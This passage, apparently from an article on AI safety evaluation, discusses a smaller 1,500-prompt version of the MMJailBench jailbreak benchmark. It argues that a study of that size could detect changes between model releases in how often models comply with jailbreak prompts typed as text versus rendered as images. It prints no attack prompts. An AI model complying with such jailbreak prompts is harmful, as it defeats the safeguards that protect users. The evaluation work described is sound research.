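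Testing new releases sooner would not need a very large study. Wang and colleagues also built a smaller version of MMJailBench with 1,500 prompts, less than a tenth of the full set. Its compliance rates differed from those of the full version by 0.8 points on average and by 3.5 points at most across 32 comparisons. With 750 typed prompts and 750 rendered ones, the margin of error on a change in the gap would be about 7 points at compliance rates near 50%, and smaller at lower rates. A study that size could detect a change as large as the one between the two Qwen releases, if researchers published the typed and rendered rates separately for each model.
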